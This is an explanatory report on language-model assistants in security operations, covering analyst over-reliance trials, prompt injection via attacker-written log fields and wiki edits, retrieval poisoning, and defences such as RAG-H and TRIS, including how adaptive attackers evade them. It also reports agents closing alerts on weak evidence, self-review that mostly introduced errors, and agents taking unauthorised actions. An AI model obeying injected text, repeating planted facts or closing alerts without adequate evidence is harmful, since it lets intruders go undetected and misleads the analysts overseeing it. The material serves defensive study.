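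The payment rules rewarded speed and gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. A miss therefore lost four times as many points as a false alarm, so the threshold for calling an email malicious was 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The aware group knew that an email with a benign verdict had only about a 5% chance of being malicious. Someone who copied all 25 verdicts without opening an email would have scored 35 of 40 points. Based on the table, the aware group averaged about 33 and the control group about 29. Some analysts who missed the planted attack may therefore have made a sensible choice under the rules of the trial, but a SOC that escalates at a 2% risk needs analysts to examine emails with benign verdicts much more closely.

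The agent's real errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the planted ones, although Bono checked that the borrowed explanations did not obviously contradict the emails. The participants were using the agent for the first time, so the trial can't show how reliance develops over months. Bono removed 13 responses that scored below 40% (three from the aware group, six from the blind group and four from the control group) and reports that this did not change the overall findings. He works for the company that sells the agent, and no independent group has yet published a repeat of the trial.

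### Does anyone need to review the benign verdicts?

Bono argues that nobody does, because analysts who see a benign verdict usually agree with it and the review takes time. But the aware group still caught 54% of the planted missed attacks. The following calculation, which is not in Bono's paper, applies the trial's error rates to a queue of five attacks and 20 harmless emails:

| Arrangement | Attacks found | False alarms per queue |
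|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80% | 1.0 |
| Analysts review malicious verdicts only | 70% | 0.5 |
| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 81% | 3.2 |
| Analysts work without the agent | 82% | 7.1 |

The 70% is the agent's recall of 80% multiplied by the 88% of correct malicious verdicts that analysts confirm. Reviewing the benign verdicts adds about 11 points, because analysts catch 54% of the 20% of attacks that the agent misses. If analysts review only the malicious verdicts, they find fewer attacks than the agent does alone, because they reject 12% of its correct warnings. They also remove about half of its false alarms.

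Assuming an agent with 80% recall, Bono reports no significant difference in recall between analysts who review only malicious verdicts and the control group. The averages are 70% and 79%, and the estimated difference after adjusting for experience is 4 points. One of the trial's opening questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either way. The lack of a significant difference does not show that it did, especially since the estimate lies outside that band.

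Reviewing the 20 emails with benign verdicts takes 36 minutes, at about 1.8 minutes each. For each additional attack found, an analyst would spend just over an hour and raise about five false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the ratio assumed for FIN-07, the additional review is worthwhile when more than about 0.5% of benign verdicts are wrong, leaving aside the analyst's time. In the trial, 5% were wrong. If only 1% of reported emails were malicious and the agent still caught 80% of them, about 0.2% of its benign verdicts would be wrong, and following Bono's recommendation would do less harm.

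The answer therefore depends on the agent's recall and the base rate, and the trial measured recall only roughly. An agent with a true recall of 80% would catch all 11 malicious emails in a sample about 9% of the time, so the agent's perfect score on the original sample does not rule out a much lower recall. Bono chose 80% because it was close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. A SOC cannot tell whether that figure holds for its own mail unless it reviews some benign verdicts.

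### When several people ask the same model

A second kind of over-reliance appears only in groups, where people who consult the same model may give more similar answers, including wrong ones. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, looked for this in two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. Both groups did six tasks, including recognising phishing, ranking passwords by strength and choosing a response to suspicious logins.

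The students with a model did better on most of the easier tasks. The gap was largest for a legitimate message, which 88% of them recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group. Their answers were also more uniform. When the students matched four defences to four threats, everyone with a model paired backup systems with ransomware and decoys with long-term intruders, according to the paper's chart, while 55% of the unaided group made each of these choices. On one hard question about sharing threat intelligence, several students with a model chose the wrong defence.

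On the open questions, the students with a model gave broader and better organised answers, but some suggestions came only from the unaided group. These included practical ones, such as fingerprint login and isolating the email server from the internal network, and a bad one, showing everybody the victim's mistake. Variety is useful when a group can discard its bad ideas. It also matters when two people must approve a risky step, because a second analyst who has consulted the same assistant may repeat the first one's mistake.

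Pekaric and colleagues also argue that resilient people benefit more from a model. Scores on a questionnaire about how well people recover from stress correlated with accuracy at 0.86 in the group with a model and 0.49 in the unaided group. With so few students, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire scores in the group with a model also varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.88 points on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between people.

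The study did not randomly assign the students, and the unaided group was on average more than four years older. It also did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it could not measure an over-reliance rate. The results are a reason to test for shared errors among analysts, but they do not show how common such errors are.

### What practitioners say about trust

The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of invented content. The researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves, which may have made it more prominent. One security chief described the main worry as having moved "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", that is, from false alarms to attacks that a model wrongly dismisses. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, and people may be reluctant to say how little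 they check.

A majority wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. The Microsoft trial suggests that this would only partly work. Aware analysts accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, so many of the extra false alarms from a more cautious agent would reach the next stage.

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied what people write without an interviewer present. They collected 892 relevant posts from three security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025, and classified the opinions in them:

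| Subject | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Use grew despite the doubts about reliability. Among posts that discussed adoption, the share describing active use rose from 7 of 26 between November 2023 and September 2024 to 181 of 312 in the following 11 months. Most active use was for work such as scripts and reports, where a mistake is easier to find, so the growth does not mean that people were relying on tools they distrusted. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine tasks to a model with little human involvement.

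Some posts describe how much work checking takes. One practitioner, whose SOC had replaced its conventional automation with a language model, wrote that the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. By contrast, a senior analyst reported that average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. That analyst's team reviews the model's analysis and does not let it take actions, but the post gives no figure for how many errors the reviewers catch in so short a time.

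Some forum posts may also show under-reliance. In nine, the writer rejected language models altogether, mostly without giving a reason. Other writers preferred conventional automation for predictable tasks because it is cheaper and simpler, which is reasonable if the existing tool works. Whether someone under-relies on a language model depends on how well it does the task, which is rarely clear from a forum post.

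Nath and colleagues could not verify the jobs of the people posting, and they note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than other practitioners. People may also be more likely to post after a striking success or failure, so the 55 negative comments on reliability cannot be treated as an error rate. Like the interviews, the study measures attitudes, which may not predict behaviour. In the phishing trial, almost half of the analysts in the aware group missed the planted attack, even though they knew that about one benign verdict in 20 was wrong.

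### "A person reviews it, so errors are caught"

SOCs often say an assistant is safe to use because an analyst reviews its answers. The review works only if the analyst has evidence that does not depend on the assistant, enough time to examine it, the skill to recognise the error, and the willingness to overrule the verdict. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, analysts would catch about 66% of errors (0.9⁴).

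**Independent evidence.** If the analyst on FIN-07 sees only the log entry and the wiki page that the assistant cited, they cannot find out that the script read the payroll folder, however careful they are. In the Microsoft trial, analysts could open the email's text, links and attachments, and screenshots of the linked pages, whatever the agent had concluded. Hidden evidence therefore did not cause the 46%, and the rate could be higher in a SOC where the assistant selects what the analyst sees.

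Thurner and colleagues' interviewees named time pressure, heavy workloads and exhaustion among the causes of over-reliance. A SOC that introduces an assistant to save time may also raise the number of alerts each analyst has to close, which removes the time for checking the assistant's answers. The trial rewarded speed but did not vary the time available, so it did not measure how time pressure affects reliance.

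The control group missed 17% of the emails used for the planted missed attacks, so reviewers would have missed some even if they had ignored the agent. Interviewees expected analysts with little expertise to trust a model more than senior colleagues do, but years of experience may be a poor guide to skill. In the trial, analysts with less than a year of experience recognised 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests this is because they do more phishing triage in their daily work.

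**Willingness to overrule.** Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled, so skill does not explain the other 29 points. Either the benign verdict or the order of the emails discouraged analysts from looking closely or disagreeing. The interviewees blamed habit and growing trust, and said analysts may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that review catches some errors. In the trial, review caught 54% of the wrong benign verdicts and 46% of the wrong malicious ones. A SOC that relies on review should measure what share of each its own review catches.

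### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is for analysts to record their own judgement before seeing the assistant's. The control group's results suggest what this might achieve. Its members judged the same kind of emails without seeing a verdict and caught 83% of the planted missed attacks, compared with 54% in the aware group. If analysts reviewed benign verdicts this way and malicious ones as before, they would find about 87% of all attacks, using the same calculation as in the earlier table. But they would also flag about a third of the harmless emails. In a queue of 20 benign verdicts, the analyst and the assistant would disagree on seven or eight, and on average fewer than one of these would be an attack.

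The estimate assumes that analysts keep to their first judgement after seeing the verdict, which the trial did not test. A SOC could send disagreements to a second analyst who has seen neither judgement. Doing this for every alert would be too much work, but it is feasible for a random sample and for alerts on machines that hold sensitive data. On FIN-07, the analyst would read the raw log entries and write down "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain" before opening claim (d).

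Planted test cases measure over-reliance directly. The SOC inserts a known attack with a false benign verdict into the queue and records whether the analyst accepts it, as Bono did. It should also give some of these cases to analysts without the verdict, to learn how hard they are. A team needs about 100 cases to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. With 20 cases for one analyst, the margin is about 22 points, which is too wide to judge individuals. Supervisors have to know which cases are false so nobody disconnects a real machine. If analysts learn to recognise the test cases, the results will overstate how well they perform in everyday work. Test cases may also keep analysts alert, but neither the trial nor the interviews measured this.

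The evidence for telling analysts how accurate the system is is weaker. The aware group received correct figures and still missed almost half of the planted attacks. The trial had no group that saw the verdicts without the figures, so the figures may have helped somewhat. They may also have encouraged reliance, because 95% sounds safe. If analysts were also given the SOC's threshold for escalation, they would at least know what to do with the figure.

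Explanations alone are not a safeguard either. In the trial, every planted verdict came with a plausible explanation, so nobody can tell whether the explanations reduced or increased over-reliance. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would help answer this. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure while the researchers varied the reasoning, citations and confidence figures shown.

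Pekaric and colleagues suggest that an assistant should ask users to explain their decision or consider an opposing view, and adapt its guidance to each person. They did not test these ideas, and adapting the guidance would require the SOC to collect psychological data about its staff. Some interviewees in the Thurner study recommended awareness training and clear rules. Rules alone may not be enough, since one security chief reported that employees forwarded data to their private email accounts to use ChatGPT. The interviewees also recommended many safeguards that they had not put in place. Almost all mentioned retrieval as protection against invented content, but only one used it.

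### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers build their skill through practice, and the assistant takes over much of the work that gives them that practice. Nath and colleagues describe this as a circular dependency, because overseeing a model requires experienced analysts, but people gain that experience through the entry-level work that SOCs are now automating. An analyst in the Thurner interviews made the same point by asking how many people can still read a conventional map, and predicted a generation that could not run a SOC without a model.

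These are predictions, and neither study tested analysts' skills over time. If Bono is right that newer analysts did better in the trial because they triage phishing more often, analysts who stop doing this work may get worse at it. If every report judged benign were closed automatically, analysts would also rarely see ordinary reported email, which they need to know to recognise what is unusual.

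Models may also help people learn. A security chief in the interviews said that a retrieval-based training tool, which generated exercises by topic and skill level, had made preparing new employees much faster. The vendor Dropzone offers a model that guides junior analysts through live investigations. Faster preparation does not show that trainees can notice when the model is wrong, so a training tool should test for that separately.

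A SOC can protect these skills by having every analyst regularly handle some alerts without the assistant. Those alerts take longer, but the SOC can use the results to measure its analysts' unaided error rate, which it needs to interpret the planted test cases. If that rate rises over several months, the SOC has direct evidence that its analysts are losing the ability to check the assistant's answers.

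## Sources that an attacker can write to

An analyst who can still read raw logs knows that an intruder may have written part of them. Much of the evidence in a SOC records what an adversary did, and it includes some of the adversary's own text. A web server logs the page address that a visitor requests and the name that the visitor's software reports. A login service logs the username someone tried, even if it belongs to nobody. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that an outsider can fill such fields without an account, as long as there is a public server to send traffic to. A SOC assistant therefore regularly reads text written by the people the SOC is trying to catch, whereas a model that answers questions about a company's holiday policy mostly reads text written by colleagues.

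### Authentic, intact, true and safe to show

A record is authentic if it comes from its stated source, and intact if nobody has changed it since. It is true if its contents match the facts. It is safe to show a model if its text will not divert the model from its task. Signatures and hashes help establish only that a record is authentic and intact.

Suppose the log entry behind claim (a) also contains the command line, the full text of the command that started the script on FIN-07. The EDR software recorded it correctly and nobody has altered it. The entry could still be misleading, because whoever started the script chose the command line and perhaps the program's name. An intruder could have added text that makes the job look routine.

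The wiki page behind claim (b) has a different weakness, because anyone with an account can edit it. The assistant's copy dates from 2024, but suppose an intruder had used a stolen staff account to add the address on 7 September 2026, the day before the alert. The page would be authentic and intact, and its revision history would name a real employee. It would also be recent, so an assistant that gives newer sources more weight would rely on it more. Lines changed just before an alert therefore need checking, as do old lines that may be out of date.

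### Injected instructions and planted facts

Prompt injection is text in the data that the model treats as an instruction. Without logging in to the assistant, an attacker can place this text in a log field, an email or a web page that the assistant later reads. It might make the model call an alert benign, leave an attack out of a report or misuse a tool. Pandey and Bhujang found that summarization was the task most vulnerable to injection, ahead of classifying log entries and recommending a response, though they tested only GPT-4o-mini on synthetic logs.

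Poisoning a document collection means adding or editing documents so that retrieval finds them and the model repeats a false claim. The false text need not contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions can miss it, and a person may believe the claim too. One false line about an address on a wiki page can affect the answer to every later question about that address. The claim may also survive in old tickets after someone corrects the page.

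David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains why filters are unlikely to remove prompt injection altogether. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log line as one sequence, and predicts the next fragment of text from all of it.

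Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions from the right place, mark the data, or try to detect attacks. Each of these adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying mechanism lacks. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and warns against products that claim to stop it. The argument is based on how current models work and doesn't prove that prevention is impossible. The article recommends measures that make attacks harder, but advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

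### Deciding what to admit

A SOC can control which documents enter the collection. It should record how reliable each source has been and who can write to it. Even an accurate wiki may be editable by every employee, and by anyone who steals an employee's password. The SOC can hold new documents from unknown publishers until someone has reviewed them. It can also require a second person to approve each edit to the few internal pages that benign verdicts often depend on, such as address lists and backup schedules. Locking the whole wiki would probably just stop people from correcting it.

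Logs are different, because a SOC cannot refuse to record an attacker's traffic. It can still distinguish the parts of an entry that its own equipment measured from the parts that someone else supplied:

| Evidence on FIN-07 | Who can influence it | A check from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Program name and command line | Anyone who can run a program on FIN-07 | Job history on the deployment server |
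| Destination and time of the connection | The attacker chooses them, but the firewall records them | EDR record of the same connection |
| Address list on the wiki | Anyone with a staff account | Public address registry, or the provider itself |
| Ticket about the provider's new addresses | Staff, and outsiders if the system turns emails into tickets | The colleague who runs the backups |

Two sources corroborate each other only if the same attacker could not have written both. A wiki page and a ticket do not corroborate each other if one stolen account can edit both. A deployment server's job history can corroborate either of them unless the attacker also controls that server.

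A sensible rule is that text an attacker could have written may raise suspicion but cannot by itself justify closing an alert. Attackers could exploit this rule by planting suspicious text to waste analysts' time, but a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed attack. On FIN-07, neither the program's name nor the wiki page would be enough to close the alert. Even a correct registry entry would not rule out an attack if the backup provider sells storage to the public, because the attacker may be one of its customers.

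### Marking data and removing free text

When log text goes into the prompt, the system should mark it as data. It can put tags around each field and tell the model that nothing between them is an instruction. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, this cut the average success rate of injections from 27% to 17%. Adding a phrase filter lowered the rate to 13%, and restricting the model to a few fixed answers instead lowered it to 12%. These averages cover four kinds of attack, one of which never worked on the tested model, so the more effective kinds had higher success rates than these.

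Leaving out free text altogether is safer. A parser, ordinary software that splits a log entry into its fields, can pass on only values with a fixed format. An IPv4 address, for example, consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, so it cannot contain a sentence. For claim (a), the model would receive the machine, the time, the hash of the script and whether the program carries the deployment tool's signature (yes, no or not recorded). On FIN-07 the signature value would be "not recorded", which would make the claim's weak point visible. The analyst would see the program's name and the command line on the screen, next to the answer.

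Withholding text that an attacker could have written also deprives the model of evidence. Command lines often reveal what an attacker was doing, and analysts often ask a model to explain them. One compromise is to send the command line to a separate model call that has no tools and must choose a description from a fixed list, such as "downloads a file" or "changes an account". An injection could still cause a wrong choice, but its text could not reach the model that writes the answer.

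### RAG-H

Ceraku, in *RAG-H*, combines several defences in a system designed for SOCs. It has four stages:

1. *Ingestion.* Software checks each document's signature, required fields and source, looks for embedded instructions, and combines the results into a trust score. It rejects documents with a low score and labels those with a medium score as low confidence.
2. *Retrieval.* The system makes a shortlist of documents similar to the question, then ranks the shortlist by credibility. A document gains credibility when other credible documents support it and when analysts have confirmed material from the same source.
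3. *Generation.* Fixed rules delete lines that resemble instructions. The model writes an answer and checks it.
4. *Operation.* The system combines the earlier signals into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, or if the system has detected a contradiction, it blocks automatic action and sends the case to an analyst. Recommendations always need an analyst's approval, and drastic steps such as isolating a machine also need enough evidence.

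Ceraku tested the RAG-H defence with GPT-4o-mini on 300 threat intelligence documents, 90 of them poisoned, and 100 automatically generated questions. The system retrieved five documents for each question. Without RAG-H, a median of three were poisoned, although poisoned documents made up only 30% of the collection. With RAG-H, the median fell to two, which may still be enough to mislead a model.

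RAG-H also gave fewer correct answers than the undefended system, on both the clean and the poisoned collection. Ceraku attributes this to refusals, which the test counted as errors. That may be right, but because the score mixes refusals with wrong answers, we can't tell from it whether the remaining answers were more reliable. The trust checks added only milliseconds to retrieval, and the system overall was faster than the undefended one because refusals are short. However, each refused question goes back to an analyst, and the test used simulated analyst feedback.

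The paper's results compare only the complete system with an undefended one, so they cannot support its conclusion that checks at ingestion and retrieval provide most of the protection. The system's rules for deleting suspicious lines are a form of the phrase blocking that David C warns about. Analyst feedback may be another weak point, because if an analyst accepts a wrong answer based on a planted document, the reputation of the document's source rises. Many analysts accepted wrong verdicts in the Microsoft phishing trial.

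### TRIS

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that sits between retrieval and the model. It targets false facts, not injected instructions. A planted passage has to match the question closely enough for retrieval to find it, and it has to contain a claim that the model will repeat. TRIS looks for signs of this in three ways:

- *Clustering* turns the retrieved passages into vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest.
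- *Structural filtering* discards a passage if its opening repeats too much of the question.
- *Consistency checking* asks a language model to answer the question from memory, then discards passages that clearly contradict that answer, unless they appear to contain a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

The standard setting always uses clustering and structural filtering, and runs the slow consistency check only when those two disagree. The researchers tested it with GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 questions from each of three public collections, with five planted passages per question:

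| Question set | Correct, no attack | Correct, attack without TRIS | Correct, attack with TRIS | Attack succeeded without TRIS | Attack succeeded with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76% | 33% | 74% | 67% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 13% | 58% | 87% | 14% |
| MS MARCO | 82% | 32% | 76% | 64% | 4% |

HotpotQA questions require evidence from several documents, and TRIS sometimes discarded one of them. Structural filtering provided most of the protection, and alone reduced successful attacks on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. A second embedding model for the clustering was an important part of the original design but made no measurable difference.

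The results were worse when attackers knew about the defence and reworded their passages. Structural filtering then removed almost nothing, and 32% of attacks on Natural Questions succeeded. Running the consistency check on every question cut this to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question. An agent that ran ten searches on one alert would take about three minutes longer. Clustering and structural filtering together added only about 12 milliseconds. In small follow-up tests, two earlier defences did about as well as TRIS once the researchers configured them fairly, and the paper withdraws its claim that TRIS is better against attackers who adapt.

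TRIS may protect a SOC less well than these figures suggest. The consistency check depends on what the model learned in training, which for a public model doesn't include who owns an address on a company's wiki. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time, which did no harm but added no protection. Clustering could also discard the one ticket about the provider's new addresses because most of the other passages repeat the old information. Attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time when the system retrieved only five passages, compared with 3–4% when it retrieved ten or more. On FIN-07, TRIS would therefore have to filter all 14 search results before the system cuts them to three.

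### Gaps in the research on defences

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 works published up to April 2026, including 64 mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. Of the attacks, 42 start by planting content in the collection, but only four defences act at that stage. Two of those four trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, so they help only after the system has given one. These counts do not measure how dangerous the attacks are, and this literature rarely covers ordinary controls such as edit permissions. Still, a SOC that wants to protect its collection will find few tested methods.

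Most defences also assume that the attacker has chosen particular questions or records in advance. Nearly half of the attacks (31 of 64) have a wider aim, such as influencing the answer to any future question about a topic or extracting as much of the collection as possible. Only two of the 56 defences address such attacks, and both mainly protect confidential text. This gap affects SOCs directly because an intruder who edits a wiki page before breaking in cannot know exactly what the analyst will ask.

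Newer planted passages are fluent and fit in with the documents around them, so filters that search for odd text struggle to detect them. Few of the defences were tested against attackers who knew about them. Xu and colleagues recommend relying more on where a passage came from and how it affects answers across many questions. A SOC with good provenance records can at least reopen the affected alerts once it finds a false page.

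### Limiting what the model may do

Some attacks will get through, and the damage they cause depends on what the model can do. David C cites the rule that a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. If a SOC applied this rule literally, an assistant that had read an intruder's command line could no longer search the logs. A SOC can get close to the rule by separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that calls the tools, and passing only fixed values between them. Ordinary software has to enforce the limits, because an injection could cause the model to ignore them.

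The NCSC added interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. Each agent should have its own identity, short-lived credentials and, where possible, only the network connections it needs. Operators should be able to stop it immediately. The network limit matters because an assistant that can read internal records and contact outside addresses could send the records out. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right.

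ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC has a framework for rating the risk of defensive actions, and that the lowest-risk ones often involve advising a person. In a SOC, however, bad advice can still do harm, because an intruder may only need an analyst to believe a false benign verdict and close the ticket. Read-only access stops the assistant from deleting logs, but it doesn't prevent this.

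Official advice is stricter about agents in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six agencies including the NCSC, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Triage on a machine in the finance department meets neither condition. A SOC that followed this advice strictly would not use agents for much of the work that vendors now offer them for.

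### Access rights at retrieval

An assistant can also reveal restricted information without any attack on its sources. It often has wider access than the people who use it, because it has to search many systems. Suppose the personnel department is investigating the employee who uses FIN-07, and its confidential notes are in the index. A junior analyst asks who uses the machine, and the assistant mentions the investigation. The answer may be accurate and well supported, but the analyst had no right to see it. The joint guide calls this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a system with more privileges to act for them.

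To prevent this, the system has to apply the analyst's rights before any text reaches the model:

1. When it indexes a document, it stores the access rules with every passage.
2. When a question arrives, it identifies the analyst and looks up their current rights.
3. It removes the passages that the analyst may not read, then ranks the rest and builds the prompt.
4. If an agent searches again, the system repeats the check.

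Filtering the finished answer is much less reliable, because the model may have paraphrased the restricted text or drawn a conclusion from it. Permissions should be checked repeatedly because people change jobs and lose access. The joint guide warns that a system which checks permissions only at start-up may continue to act on an outdated approval. The log should name the analyst as well as the assistant, because otherwise a search that the analyst had no right to make looks like a normal action by a trusted system.

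In some collections, records link to one another, such as a user to a machine and the machine to a ticket. Xu and colleagues describe Retrieval Pivot, a method that checks the requester's rights at every link, because permission to see the machine does not imply permission to see the ticket.

Access rules do not prevent every leak. The survey covers attacks that use carefully chosen questions to find out whether a collection contains a particular document, even if the system never displays that document. Other attacks recover large parts of a collection through many questions, each of which may look harmless. A SOC can limit how much one account retrieves and look for unusual series of questions, though an analyst working on a large incident may produce a similar pattern.

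Access rights also reduce coverage. If the system removes restricted passages, "nothing found" means only that it found nothing this analyst may read. Telling the analyst that three documents were withheld would warn them of the gap, but it would also reveal that the documents exist. The assistant can instead attach the same notice to every answer that the search covered only sources open to this analyst. If a verdict depends on what might be missing, the analyst can ask a colleague with wider access to repeat the search.

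## What must be shown before the system is given authority

In the FIN-07 case, an analyst still reviews the assistant's verdict before closing the ticket. If the SOC lets the assistant close alerts without review, nobody will open the wiki page, notice the failed registry lookup or ask about the payroll folder. The SOC therefore has to check the whole system, instead of one answer, before giving it that authority.

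High assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim about a system in a stated use. An example of such a claim is "This version of the assistant closes fewer than 1% of the real attacks among alerts of one type on our office workstations." It specifies the system, the use and a number that a test could contradict, whereas "The assistant is reliable" is too vague to justify.

Assurance requires reasons that someone outside the team could inspect and reject. People often mistake accuracy, compliance or trust for it. Accuracy may serve as evidence, but an assistant can be right on 99% of past alerts and still have missed every attack among them. Compliance means that the SOC follows a rule, such as keeping logs for six months, which it can do perfectly even if the assistant misses attacks. Analysts' trust may grow simply because nobody has noticed the errors.

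### An assurance case for closing one type of alert

An assurance case sets out those reasons as a structured argument. It divides a claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each and names what would defeat it. Safety engineers have long written such cases for railways and nuclear plants.

Suppose the SOC wants the assistant to close one type of alert without a person, namely a script on a staff workstation contacting an address that is new to that workstation. The SOC excludes machines that hold payroll or customer data. Its main claim is that the assistant may close these alerts until someone changes the model, the prompt or the data sources. The details below are invented:

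| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can close only alerts of this type | A fixed rule sorts the alerts, and staff have checked it on six months of past alerts | An alert also carries a second warning, such as a disabled sensor, and the rule ignores it |
| It closes fewer than 1% of the attacks | It closed none of 300 attacks from many separate intrusions, none of which its developers had seen | Most of the 300 come from one intrusion, or someone has since replaced the model |
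| It closes an alert only on complete, positive evidence | Software checks that every required search finished and that a source outside the attacker's reach explains the event | A log source stopped sending records and the software did not notice |
| It can change nothing else | Testers tried other actions with the assistant's account, and all of them failed | The account shares a role with another tool |
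| The SOC finds wrong closures in time | Analysts reinvestigate a random sample every week without seeing the verdicts | The SIEM deletes the logs before the review |

The second sub-claim limits the share of attacks that the assistant closes, because a limit on the share of closed alerts that turn out to be attacks would be too easy to meet where attacks are rare.

FIN-07 would not qualify for automatic closure because it belongs to the finance department, and the software check in the third row would block the closure anyway. The registry lookup timed out, the firewall search left out 128 laptops, and the log entry did not record whether the program carried a valid signature.

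The third row is necessary because common agent designs have no such rule. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five designs, which made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. In four of the five, fewer searches returned records before a closure than before an escalation. The ReAct agent averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating. Harmless events may leave fewer related records, so the gap does not prove that the agents were careless. But closing an alert should take more evidence than escalating it, because a closed alert, unlike an escalated one, usually gets no second look.

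If a vendor also argues that the assistant checks its own work, the SOC needs to know how many decisions that kind of review corrects and how many it makes wrong. In the same tests, one design reviewed its decisions and changed 95 of them, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Another answered its own checking questions and changed 157 decisions, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Review can help. In the researchers' own agent, a separate judging component corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a correct one.

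The person who writes an assurance case usually wants the SOC to approve it, so someone else should look for the defeaters, preferably with access to the test data and permission to try to break the system.

### How many attacks the test needs

Suppose the assistant catches every attack in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because the test may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent attacks is

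(1 − m)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n.

A clean result on 300 attacks thus supports a miss rate below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would turn up less than once in 20 such tests. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the SOC needs more cases to support the same claim:

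| Miss rate to rule out | Attacks needed with no misses | Attacks needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | About 30 | About 47 |
| 5% or more | About 60 | About 95 |
| 1% or more | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

Only attacks count towards n. A SOC that receives 1,000 alerts a day, 1% of them attacks, would need 300 days to collect 3,000 attacks. At the rate Ndichu and colleagues cite, one attack in 10,000 alerts, it would need about 82 years. Collecting that many for a single type of alert would take longer, so most of the test cases have to come from recorded or staged attacks.

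Whether 0.1% is the right limit depends on what the assistant replaces. Unaided analysts in the Microsoft phishing trial missed about 18% of malicious emails, and a SOC that only wants the assistant to match them needs far fewer test cases. But there is reason to hold the assistant to a stricter standard, because it may repeat the same mistake on every similar alert, whereas two analysts often make different ones.

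The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* missed 7 of 225 attack alerts, which would put the upper bound at just under 6%. But all 225 came from one simulated campaign over four days. An agent that handles one of the attacker's web requests correctly will probably handle the next hundred correctly, so the test provides much less information than 225 separate intrusions would.

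Most of the sample also came from an early stage of the attack, when the intruder was still looking for weaknesses. Only two alerts came from the intruder gaining administrator rights, a stage at which a missed attack does more harm. An agent that caught both could still have a true miss rate of up to 78% on such alerts. A SOC should therefore count its test cases by type of attack and report an upper bound on the miss rate for each.

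Some attacks can't be recognised from the alert alone. For three of the 225, the researchers found a harmless log line identical apart from its time and process number. An agent can tell such pairs apart only from the surrounding events, so more test cases won't help if nobody recorded those events.

### Tests that follow the analyst's work

The number of cases matters little if the test measures the wrong task. Chen and colleagues built *CyberThreat-Eval* from the daily work of a threat intelligence team that reads public articles about attacks and writes reports for customers. Many earlier tests used multiple-choice questions, but analysts almost never identify an attacker by choosing from a list.

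The test follows the team's three stages:

1. The model decides which of 488 articles deserve further work and gives them a priority.
2. Starting from 55 articles, it searches the web for sources that add something new.
3. It extracts technical details, such as malicious addresses and attack techniques, and explains who attacked and how.

Experts supplied the correct decisions and details for the first and third stages. The scores also include the time taken and the amount of text processed, because analysts must wait for the answer and processing text costs money.

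The results show why recall alone cannot justify authority. The published rates imply that the analysts had accepted 99 of the 488 articles. GPT-4o, reading the full articles, accepted all 99, but it also accepted 227 that the analysts had rejected, so the team would still have had to read two thirds of the articles. By the 3/n rule, finding no misses in 99 cases only supports a miss rate below about 3%.

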